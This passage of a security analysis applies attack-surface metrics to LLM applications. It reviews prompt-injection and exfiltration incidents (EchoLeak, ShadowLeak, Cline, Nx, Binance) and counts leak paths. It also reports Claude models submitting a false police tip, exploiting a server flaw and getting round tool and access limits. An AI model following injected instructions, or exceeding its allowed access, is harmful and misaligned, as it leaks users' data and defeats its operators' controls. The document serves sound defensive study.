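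| Claude Code, 2026 | Web page | Whoever controlled the page | Internet to context window | Code run by the agent | Demonstration |
| Binance, 2026 | Internal AI tool | Whoever controlled an employee's computer | One engineer's computer to two others | Control of those computers | Real attack |
| ThisBash, 2026 | Browser extension | The extension's maker | Browser to operating system | Commands on the user's computer | Demonstration |

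### The older systems

All three older cases are among the case studies that MITRE publishes with ATLAS. The Proofpoint case closely resembles the mail filter example. Proofpoint's product wrote its spam scores into each email's headers, the technical lines that travel with a message. Two researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the model. They then studied the copy to learn which features improved a message's score, and could write emails that the real filter would rate favourably. The public CVE list of software flaws records the vulnerability as CVE-2019-20634.

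The researchers needed an entry point, `receive_mail` in the example, and an exit point, `return_score`. A company can't close `receive_mail` without giving up email, but it can make the model harder to copy by hiding the score from outsiders.

The antivirus case involved Cylance, whose product used a model to judge whether a file was malicious. Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found they could get a malicious file judged "safe" by adding text from a harmless program to the end of it. The added text never ran, so the malware still worked. Because the addition could be large, a test that allowed only small changes to the input would have missed the attack.

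Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the only real attack of the three. Users sent it abusive messages in a coordinated campaign, it began to post abuse too, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. ATLAS classes this as poisoning, but some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to, which requires no learning. Tay also wrote free text in public, so it resembles an LLM application more than a spam filter.

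### Emails that made an assistant leak data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into four parts: an outsider sent an email, Copilot had access to the organisation's other content, the model followed instructions in the text it retrieved, and the application could make outbound requests. Copilot could collect private data and encode it in a request that the attacker could observe. The victim didn't need to click anything. The security company Aim Security discovered the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it and said it knew of no exploitation against customers.

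The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has two severity scores. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both organizations describe an attack over the network that needs no privileges or user action. Under the CVSS formula, such an attack scores 7.5 if it exposes a lot of data but affects only the component that contains the flaw. It scores 8.6 if the harm also reaches other components, and 9.3 if it also causes limited further harm, such as minor changes to data. Most of the gap therefore comes from a disagreement over whether the attack crossed a boundary between components, which is hard to settle for an assistant designed to combine content from many places.

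Copilot had leaked data through email before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and add what it found to a link as invisible characters. The data left when the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, but EchoLeak later used the same entry point with a channel that needed no click. After a similar leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business, Amazon stopped displaying links, which removes that channel regardless of what the model has read.

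ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, leaked data through the agent's web requests and didn't need any output to be displayed. A researcher's email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address that included it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected it. In the support assistant, the equivalent channel is `fetch_page`, which most developers would think of as a way to bring text in. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after receiving the report.

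Web pages can be entry points, just as emails can. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code after asking it to summarise a page. Anthropic replied that the agent was working as designed. The page is an entry point whether or not the case counts as a vulnerability, which depends on what the vendor promised.

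### Coding agents and malicious packages

The developers of Cline, a coding agent, used an AI model to sort bug reports on GitHub. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a report's title could make the model run commands on the project's build system. From there, an attacker could obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Days later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version that also installed the agent software OpenClaw on developers' computers. OpenClaw isn't malware, but the attacker could have installed malware the same way.

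Prompt injection got the attacker only as far as the build system. The wider harm came from a publishing credential that the build system could reach, although sorting bug reports doesn't require one. Measuring only Cline itself would have missed the entry point, which was in the system its developers used to maintain it.

The `postmark-mcp` package was an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through a service called Postmark, though its publisher had no connection with that company. Early versions worked as advertised, but in September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that a newer version sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The tool's own code leaked the messages when the assistant called it as the user asked. Because the attack didn't require misleading the model, a test of how well the model resists injected text would not have detected it.

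In August 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in the automated workflow of Nx, a set of tools for building software, to steal a publishing credential and release malicious versions. On each developer's computer, the malicious code looked for coding agents such as Claude Code and asked them to search for files that might contain passwords and keys. It then posted the results in public repositories under the victims' accounts. The attacker was already running code on these computers, so the agents made the search easier but gave little or no extra access.

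### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The largest case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Binance's account of the attack, which began well before anyone used an AI tool.

In June, an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a fake job and downloaded an assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that the computer's security software did not detect.

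On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to get into an internal AI tool, and through that tool they compromised the computers of two wallet engineers. One was the engineer from June, whose new computer held a token for deploying programs to Binance's systems. On 29 October, the attackers logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, deployed a program with the stolen token and ran a script. Five wallets then sent out 233.46 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes.

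The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports the same sequence of events and adds that the FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation North Korea denied. Neither account explains what the AI tool did or how the attackers misused it. They may have injected a prompt, exploited a bug, or given the tool instructions that it accepted from any employee. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits the last explanation but doesn't prove it.

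In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal points out that the other steps were familiar and that "none of it required a model". He also calls the theft the first large incident to raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. That is true if "large" refers to the sum stolen, but the Nx attackers had used their victims' coding agents 14 months earlier.

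The case also shows that access rights can overstate the effort an attack takes. The software metric would give an internal tool a low ratio because only employees can use it, but the attackers obtained an employee's access with a fake job offer. The metric doesn't measure how easily attackers can steal access rights.

Weizman's recent *ThisBash Escape* demonstrates a similar jump from one computer to another through Dispatch, a feature that let people send work from a phone or browser to an Anthropic agent on their computer. A malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run commands on any computer signed in to the same Claude account, so an extension on someone's home browser could reach their work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other features still let the web control an agent in this way.

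### Unintended actions with no attacker

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

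Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", so every form on every page was an available outbound channel.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists three other kinds of action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. In the link-shortening cases, an analyst who relied on the tool's configuration would have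 underestimated how many addresses the tool could reach.

The company had already disclosed more serious accidents in its security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The testers had asked for attacks, so the hostile instructions came from the system's legitimate users, and the only error was the failure to isolate the test environment.

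None of these accidents involved an attacker, but someone who injected instructions into the same agent could have used the same web forms and network connections. Accidents can therefore reveal exit points that belong to the attack surface under Manadhata and Wing's definition, which covers what an attacker can use.

### Comparison with the threat models

Text from outsiders is the most common entry point among the LLM cases, as expected from the threat models. Six of the 11 cases began with such text, which arrived in an email in three cases, a web page in two and a bug report in one. Of these six, only Cline was a real attack.

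The real attacks relied more on ordinary security failures. Those on Nx, Cline and Binance required stolen credentials, and the `postmark-mcp` attack needed only users who trusted an unknown publisher. OWASP and most of the other threat models list supply chain risks, but none of them would lead a developer to expect a fake job interview, because it targets the staff rather than the application.

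The research literature differs in emphasis from the incident reports. The user's query and the system prompt were the most studied entry points in Shahriar and colleagues' survey, but in the table, only Tay's attackers used ordinary user messages. One likely reason is that a user who persuades a chatbot to misbehave often gains little beyond what they could already do, so the result is embarrassing but seldom worth a formal report.

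None of the 14 cases involved entry through an agent's long-term memory, a message between agents, a tool description or a backdoor in a vendor's model. There is some evidence of real attempts on memory elsewhere. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, telling assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. This was closer to dishonest advertising than to theft, but it used the delayed route that the threat models describe.

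Some claims about real attacks are poorly supported. Chu cites two cases as confirmation that attackers are actively exploiting the tool and ecosystem layers of agents. The first is an espionage campaign in which the attackers used an AI agent as their own tool against other organisations. The second is a vulnerability in a browser extension, which doesn't show that anyone exploited it. Chu also introduces three "production incidents" but describes each as something that an attacker *can* do, without a date or a victim.

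### How many MCP servers can strangers reach?

Internet scans can count open entry points, whether or not anyone has used them in an incident. In July 2025 the security company Knostic used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for signs of MCP servers and found 1,862. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without requiring a login.

If those 119 were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at most about 2.5% of the servers required a login before listing their tools. But the scan probably favours open servers, because one that demands a login may be harder to recognise as an MCP server. Trend Micro, another security company, reported 492 exposed servers the same summer, counting only those with neither authentication nor encryption. The two figures measure different things, and both predate much of the growth in MCP's use.

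A scan also misses any server that runs on a user's own computer. `postmark-mcp` was an installed package, so it could leak emails without accepting connections from the internet. Rapid7, a security company, avoided this problem by looking at code. It searched for projects that used MCP's developer kits, discarded those that wouldn't run, and examined what the remaining projects' tools could do.

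Common capabilities included reading files, making web requests and querying databases. Running arbitrary code was the rarest, though Rapid7's summary gives no counts. Rapid7 judged most of the servers low-risk individually and was more worried about combinations, such as a database query together with a tool that can chain actions. Its method has the opposite weakness to Knostic's, because a project's code doesn't show how many people run it or whether strangers can reach it.

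### Biases in the records

Public records probably overrepresent demonstrations, because researchers have good reasons to publish successful ones while companies have good reasons to keep quiet about attacks. The wording of a report can also hide the difference between a demonstration and an attack on real victims. For example, the full title of *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the Copilot flaw, calls it the "first real-world" exploit of its kind because the attack worked on a product in use, but Microsoft knew of no customers who had suffered from it.

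Companies may also fail to notice their own incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from its security tests and found three accidents. SecurityWeek reports that this search missed a separate batch of transcripts, which the company came across in August while preparing material for an outside investigation. That batch contained a fourth accident, from January. Few companies keep such complete records of what their agents do, so most are less likely to find such a case.

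Academic surveys have a different gap. Chu's search excluded vendor advisories, reports by security testers and talks at hacker conferences, except for two found through citations. Most cases in the table first appeared in one of those sources or in the news.

Incident databases differ in what they include. A CVE entry records a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it, so EchoLeak has one although it has no known victims. The AI Incident Database covers harm or near-harm involving an AI system, with or without an attacker. ATLAS includes both real incidents and exercises by researchers, and labels which is which.

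The OECD's incident monitor is broader still. *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes a company whose AI review tools failed to detect a flaw in its Bitcoin wallets. *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) describes criminals who used AI to make deepfakes and find weaknesses. Both involve AI and large thefts, but no attacker sent data into the victim's AI system in either case. Anyone using the monitor's totals to weight the entry points of an LLM application would first have to remove cases like these.

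## What happens when the software metric is applied to an LLM application?

With one plausible set of weights, the mail filter and the support assistant get the same score on Manadhata and Wing's metric. Accounting for prompt injection raises the filter's score by a fifth and more than triples the assistant's, although neither system's code has changed.

### The method sum for the two example systems

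This calculation covers only the metric's sum for functions, and all the values are illustrative. Effort is 1 for a function that anyone can use, 3 for one that requires a customer account and 5 for one that requires a staff login.

The damage values represent the harm that each function could do through its normal work. For the mail servers they represented privilege, but they can't here because someone who misleads the support assistant only gets its functions to do their normal work. Reading an email has a value of 1, looking up a customer's record has 3, and sending an email has 5 because the email can carry the record to anyone. In the mail filter, a customer's correction has a value of 3 and an import of training data has 5, since a bad import could spoil the whole model.

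| System | Function | Damage/effort, going by access rights | Damage/effort, allowing for injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | `receive_mail` | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Mail filter | `take_user_report` | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Mail filter | `import_training_data` | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Mail filter | `return_score` | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| **Mail filter total** | | **3.33** | **4.00** |
| Support assistant | `read_email` | 1/1 | 1/1 |
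| Support assistant | `fetch_page` | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Support assistant | `staff_chat` | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Support assistant | `query_db` | 3/5 | 3/1 |
| Support assistant | `send_email` | 5/5 | 5/1 |
| Support assistant | `render_reply` | 1/5 | 1/1 |
| **Support assistant total** | | **3.33** | **10.53** |

The first set of ratios is based on the access rights the developers intended. Only staff can ask the assistant to look up a record or send an email, so both functions have an effort of 5.

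The second set assumes that text in a stranger's email can trigger whatever the system does with it. This adds very little in the mail filter. Any email makes the filter compute and return a score, so the effort for `return_score` falls from 3 to 1. In the assistant, the same email can lead to a database query, an outgoing message and a formatted reply, so the effort for all three functions falls from 5 to 1.

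Two other ways of counting would raise the assistant's total further. If the stranger's email can also make the assistant fetch a page, `fetch_page` becomes 1/1 and the total is 11.20. The second follows Manadhata and colleagues, who counted a function twice if people could reach it with two levels of access. By that rule, `query_db` would count once for staff and once for strangers, and the totals would be 4.33 for the filter and 12.33 for the assistant.

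### Other weights

Changing the weights could reverse the ranking of the two FTP servers, so the same test is worth running here. In the table, the lowest damage and effort values stay at 1 while the step between levels varies.

| Step between damage values | Step between effort values | Filter, by access rights | Assistant, by access rights | Filter, with injection | Assistant, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
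| 1 | 1 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 7.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 10.53 |
| 20 | 1 | 25.67 | 22.83 | 26.17 | 64.83 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.05 | 2.61 | 4.00 | 64.07 |

The tie at 3.33 is a coincidence. Whole-number steps from 1 to 20 give 400 combinations. Going by access rights, the filter has the larger total in 377 of them, usually because customers can reach `take_user_report` but only staff can reach `query_db`.

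If prompt injection is counted, the assistant has the larger total under all 400 sets of weights, by a factor of 2 to 16. The filter's two most harmful functions still require a login, but the assistant's do not. The result therefore depends much less on the weights than on the assumption that a stranger's email can trigger the tools.

### Why the tools become indirect entry points

The jump from 3.33 to 10.53 follows from Manadhata and Wing's definition of an indirect entry point, a function that receives outside data through another function. In the assistant, `read_email` puts the stranger's message in the context window. The function that runs the model reads that text, so it is an indirect entry point. The model's output may contain a tool request, which `query_db` needs in order to run, so the stranger's data can also reach `query_db` and every other tool the model can call.

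The metric doesn't fit the assistant exactly, because Manadhata and Wing require that the state after one function *implies* that the next can run. After reading an email, the model may request a database query or just write a reply, so reading the email allows a query but doesn't guarantee one. However, their proof uses the implication only to show that the second function follows the first in at least one possible run, which is true of the assistant if the model can be misled even once.

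The published measurements mostly left out these entry points. Manadhata and colleagues counted 13 in the Cyrus mail server, 12 in Courier and none in either FTP server. Cyrus's 13 contributed about 11% of its method sum. In the assistant, the three functions that a stranger can reach only through the model contribute 85% of the method sum.

The practical difficulty also differs. Manadhata and colleagues had no program that could trace data from one C function to the next. For a simple LLM application, the analyst doesn't need one, because all the text goes into the context window and the model can call every tool. The analyst can quickly list the indirect entry points, but the list doesn't distinguish one tool from another.

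Researchers who study agents describe the problem in similar terms. Dehghantanha gives two conditions for the misuse of a tool, neither of which is an access right: the tool must be present, and the model must control its parameters. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, extends the security boundary beyond the model to include the workflow around it, because the model's output can become a command, a file edit or a request to another system.

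### Access rights as a measure of effort

In the formal model, a function can run only if the caller has the necessary access rights. The company's database checks a credential when `query_db` connects to it, but that credential belongs to the assistant and is valid regardless of whose text led to the query. The check therefore doesn't measure how hard the attack was for the stranger, even when it works perfectly.

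One problem is that the metric's model has only one user, who represents the attacker. The support assistant has at least two users, the stranger who writes the email and the staff member whose session acts on it. Manadhata and Wing say that their model can't yet represent attacks in which one user of a system affects the others. Their example is a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the computer has no capacity left for other users. Indirect prompt injection also lets one user affect another, so an analyst has to know about it in advance and lower the effort values by hand.

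An effort of 1 may also be too low. The stranger needs no access rights but must write a message that the model will follow, which might take one attempt or a thousand. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing the risks of AI agents, estimates this work directly. It first compares the attacker's skill with the skill that the attack requires, then estimates the chance that the attack will get past the existing defences. This would distinguish a model that is easily manipulated from one that is not, but it requires the assumptions about the attacker that Manadhata and Wing deliberately avoided.

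Human approval is hard to score for the same reason. Suppose a staff member has to approve every email before the assistant sends it. An analyst could restore `send_email` to 5/5, cutting the total from 10.53 to 6.53. That is fair if the staff member reads each message carefully. If they click "approve" two hundred times a day, the stranger's real effort is much closer to 1, even though the access rights are the same.

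### Comparing different kinds of system

The metric is only for comparing similar systems, so the equal totals of 3.33 don't mean that the mail filter and the support assistant were equally exposed, and the later totals of 4.00 and 10.53 don't show which one is more exposed.

The damage values show why. Importing bad training data and sending out a customer's record both have a value of 5, but the first makes a spam filter useless and the second breaches privacy, and no common unit makes those harms equal. Another analyst might also raise `render_reply` from 1 to 5, because its links can leak the same record that `send_email` can. The assistant would then start at 4.13, and there would be no tie.

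The metric does allow a comparison between the assistant and an imaginary version that obeys only staff. Both have the same functions, but three are easier to reach in the real one. By Manadhata and Wing's theorem about privileges and access rights, every potential attack on the imaginary version is also possible on the real one. This justifies saying that prompt injection increases the assistant's attack surface measurement.

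The result doesn't justify saying that the assistant is three times as exposed. Manadhata and Wing describe their numbers as a ratio scale, on which that claim would be meaningful, but the theorem establishes only the order. In the table of weights above, the same change multiplies the assistant's total by about 2 with the smallest steps and by about 25 with the largest.

A company could also use the metric to compare support assistants from two vendors, or this year's version of one assistant with last year's. The metric was designed for these comparisons, and they are probably the ones a buyer or developer needs most.

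### When one tool dominates the total

When one very dangerous resource dominates a sum, Manadhata and Wing point to a method from risk analysis that treats extreme events separately, though they don't expect to need it for similar systems.

In the assistant, `send_email` accounts for 47% of the total once a stranger can trigger it. Suppose the developers remove it and add six tools that look up harmless facts such as opening hours and delivery times, each with a damage potential of 1 and an effort of 1. The total rises from 10.53 to 11.53, even though a stranger has lost the easiest way to get a customer's record out of the company.

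A simple remedy is to report the largest ratio next to the sum. A reader could then see that the assistant's maximum fell from 5 to 3 while its sum rose from 10.53 to 11.53. *MATRA* similarly reports both the risk from the single easiest attack path and the total over all feasible paths, because several moderate paths can matter even when none stands out.

Reporting the maximum doesn't capture the extra risk from combinations of tools, since `query_db` adds 3 whether or not the assistant can send the result to an outsider. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), a study of the agent software OpenClaw, also proposes a weighted sum, but it includes a factor for the extra privilege an attacker gains. According to the study, a new capability can increase exposure disproportionately when it opens several attack paths that depend on one another. A sum can reflect this only if someone recalculates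 the other weights for each new tool, which is one reason to consider counting paths instead.

### Tools that appear or change while the agent runs

Calculating the method sum requires a complete list of functions. Manadhata and colleagues could find the mail servers' channels by watching the servers run. This worked because both servers opened all their channels immediately, but the researchers warned that more complex software might not.

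An application that uses MCP requests a list of tools from each server, and the list can change. *MCP*, a discussion on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, describes three kinds of server that add tools later. One kind starts with a single tool for discovering the others, which it adds only when the user or agent opts in. Another adds tools after the user logs in, and a third adds tools that suit the type of project it detects.

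If `query_db` and `send_email` came from a server of the first kind, an analyst who measured the assistant at startup would see one discovery tool instead of those two. With a ratio of 1/1 for the discovery tool, the total would be 3.53. After the server added the two tools, the total would rise to 11.53.

The current version of MCP, from July 2026, makes listing tools somewhat easier. According to the Model Context Protocol project's changelog, tool lists no longer vary between connections, and each comes with a hint about how long it will stay fresh. Servers can also notify an application when the list changes, but only if it has asked, because the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification forbids unrequested notices. The application must then act on the notice, and the Cursor discussion began with a complaint that the editor didn't do so during a session.

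Such notices depend on an honest server. In a *rug pull*, the owner of a trusted tool makes it malicious after users have approved it. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, reports that the applications then in use did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) adds that MCP itself gives an application no built-in way to detect a change made after approval.

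If an attacker rewrites a tool description, the metric's sum for data stays the same, because tool descriptions already count as untrusted data items. That is reasonable for a measure of exposure, but a company that wants to know whether an attack has begun has to compare the descriptions with earlier versions.

### How often MCP servers change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% changed their advertised description, software packages or network address between versions. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same.

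Most silent changes are probably innocent, because the category includes any rewritten description. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same registry name are more worrying. The developer might only have found a cheaper provider, but the user's data now goes somewhere else, and Kraishan notes that the protocol never notifies applications that have already installed the server.

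The registry can't supply the list of functions the metric needs. None of its 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. The descriptions Kraishan compared summarize whole servers, while the model reads a separate description of each tool. To find the tools, he had to search the servers' source code, and he recovered 69,027 declarations from 4,238 repositories.

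*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with changing servers, found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%. The share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. An old list of tools may therefore be too long as well as too short, and a tool that no longer responds would still add to the total.

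A list can also be correct while its damage values are out of date. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of GitHub's MCP server, which both have a tool of the same name for creating a repository, a store for a project's code. If the agent makes the same request to each, supplying only a name for the repository, version 1.3 creates a public repository, whose code anyone can read, and version 1.4 creates a private one. A damage potential set for one version would therefore be wrong for the other.

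Checking version numbers isn't enough to detect such changes. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks and compared later responses with the first ones. From the 22nd day onward, seven tools gave different responses, while every recorded version number stayed the same. But a different response isn't proof of tampering, since one of the seven tools reported current conditions, which are supposed to change.

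These studies suggest that a measurement of an MCP application should be dated, but they don't determine how long it stays valid. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed registry entries for 89 days, says that neither it nor earlier work had measured how often the live tool lists need rescanning.

### Mapping an agent's tools from outside

A company that buys an agent may have no access to its source code or its list of tools. SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025) presents a program called Agent Interrogator that finds an agent's tools by questioning it in ordinary language. The program first asks about the agent's general abilities, then tries to identify the specific functions behind each one. In the tests, it used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to conduct the questioning.

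The researcher, Michael Samson, ran the program 20 times on each of three versions of a deliberately insecure banking agent:

| Version of the agent | What the program found |
|---|---|
| Two built-in functions | Both functions in 19 runs, neither in the other run |
| With Gmail tools added through an MCP server | The first nine functions in all 20 runs, but some later ones in only 75%, 55% or 45% |
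| No tools | No tools in any run, which was correct |

The second result is the most useful for measurement. The agent's own prompts didn't describe the Gmail tools, so someone who read only the prompts would have missed them.

Samson attributes the missed functions to the limit of five rounds of questioning that he set for the tests. Repeating the whole process should find more of them. If each run independently has a 45% chance of finding a function, five runs have about a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

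The function with the 45% rate replies to emails, so a single run was more likely than not to miss a way of sending data out. Missing a small share of the tools can cause a large error in the score. In the support assistant, overlooking `send_email` would remove 5 of the 10.53 points.

Other errors would inflate the score. In 3 of the 20 runs, the program recorded a garbled duplicate of a function's name, which a careless analyst would count as a second tool. The program invented no tools for the agent that had none, but with only 20 runs, the true rate of inventing them could be as high as about 14%.

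The method also covers less than the metric. It doesn't question tools that are agents, so it can miss those agents' tools. It looks for functions the agent can call, so it would probably not list `render_reply`, which the application runs on the finished answer. The test agent was also built to be insecure. An agent trained to keep its tools secret might be much harder to map, although its attack surface would be just as large.

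### One text field, many possible messages

All the totals above count `read_email` once. An email of 200 words, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, could be any of 10^800 sequences. Most are nonsense, but the rest still include a vast number of different instructions. If the company replaced the support address with a web form that accepts only one of ten complaint types and an eight-digit order number, the form would allow a billion combinations. The function that reads the form would also count as one entry point with a ratio of 1/1.

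Manadhata and Wing deliberately left out individual messages. They say that data a user sends straight to a function is untrusted, but the function that receives it is already on the list, so listing the data too would count the same thing twice. Their metric is meant to count the ways into a system, not what people might send through them.

There is good reason not to count possible messages when measuring an attack surface. Ordinary software has always accepted open-ended input. A web browser runs programs written by strangers, and nobody measures its attack surface by counting the possible programs. The mail filter and the assistant differ in what they can do after reading an email, and counting messages would miss this difference because both accept the same 10^800 emails.

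The metric accounts for some limits on what an outsider can send by weighting channel protocols and data types. But the ranking of data types is based on the assumption that only program code can make a computer act, so plain text files rank among the safest. A text file can be as dangerous as a program for an LLM application, so an analyst would have to rank the data types again.

The web form does reduce the method sum if the analyst follows the text through the model and bases each tool's effort on the least trusted person whose free text reaches the model. Strangers can no longer put free text into the context window, but registered customers still can, through their comments on help pages. The effort for `query_db`, `send_email` and `render_reply` therefore rises from 1 to 3, and the total falls from 10.53 to 4.53. If the company also removed the comments, only staff could write free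 text for the model, and the total would return to 3.33.

Smaller restrictions do not lower the metric's total. The company might limit emails to 500 characters, remove hidden text or delete sentences that look like instructions. Each measure could stop some attacks, but a stranger could still write free text that reaches the model, so the total would remain 10.53.

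## Is it better to count paths from untrusted text to harmful actions?

The method sum ignores combinations of functions, so an analyst could instead count the paths from an outsider's text to a harmful action. This count falls when developers close a path and rises steeply when they connect a tool that both reads outside text and sends data out.

### Two rules of thumb

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these capabilities:

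- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data"

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", says an attacker can easily trick such an agent into handing over the data. A single connection can provide all three capabilities. He describes an MCP server for the code-sharing site GitHub that could read public bug reports (which anyone can write), open private code, and publish changes containing that code.

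The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) later acknowledged in *Prompt injection*. An agent that can't send anything out could still follow an attacker's instructions to delete a company's files.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

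- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three before a new session clears its context window should not act on its own. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions or the developer must have another reliable way to validate them. Meta adapted the idea from the Chromium browser project. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, explains that Chromium's programmers may combine any two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, but not all three.

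Meta's diagram originally marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, for instance in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply is consistent, but it requires someone to decide which systems are sensitive. An email account with an empty inbox contains no private data, but an attacker could still use it to send customers false invoices.

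Human approval may not add much protection either. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Meta itself warns that users may confirm a warning blindly.

Both rules give only a yes or no. The support assistant breaks both, and it would still break them if its developers removed one of its two ways of sending data out.

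### Counting leak paths in the support assistant

A leak path runs from an untrusted source, through a store of private data, to a way out. Because the support assistant has a single context window, any source might lead to any store and any way out. The number of leak paths is therefore a product:

untrusted sources × private stores × ways out

The assistant has two untrusted sources (`read_email` and `fetch_page`), one private store (`query_db`) and two ways to send data out (`send_email` and `render_reply`). That makes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 leak paths. An agent avoids the trifecta exactly when this product is zero.

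| Version of the assistant | Functions | Sources | Stores | Ways out | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| With web search added | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| With recipients restricted and links removed | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With web search and both restrictions | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| With six harmless look-up tools in place of `send_email` | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

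Web search brings in untrusted text through its results, and its queries can carry data to an outside server. In September 2025, a researcher showed that an agent in the note-taking application Notion could leak a client list through its search tool.

In the third version, `send_email` can send only to the company's staff, who forward the answers to customers, and the application removes links and images from everything it displays or sends. The method sum would stay at 10.53 unless the analyst also lowered the damage values. The last version's method sum rose to 11.53, although it has half as many leak paths as the original.

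The two restrictions work only together. Without approval, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails only to the user's inbox, but images in those emails could leak data when the user opened the messages.

The original count of 4 depends on `fetch_page` being limited to the company's help pages. If it can open any address, the address can carry data out, and the count becomes 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. The count is also 6 if customers can write free text in their own records, because `query_db` is then a source as well as a store.

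Even experienced developers miss some of the ways that data can leave a system. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved internet domains, but these included Anthropic's own, so an attacker could have the agent upload files to the attacker's account there. Salesforce's agent loaded images only from approved domains, but the registration of one had expired, and researchers bought that domain.

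Willison still considers an agent's ability to send data out the easiest of the three parts to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. Injected text can still enter the context window and make an answer wrong.

A count of zero therefore rules out leaks but not other harm. In the third version, text from either source could still make the assistant email a false instruction to staff. An analyst could report these two paths (2 sources × 1 action) separately from the leak count.

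### Leak paths in the mail filter

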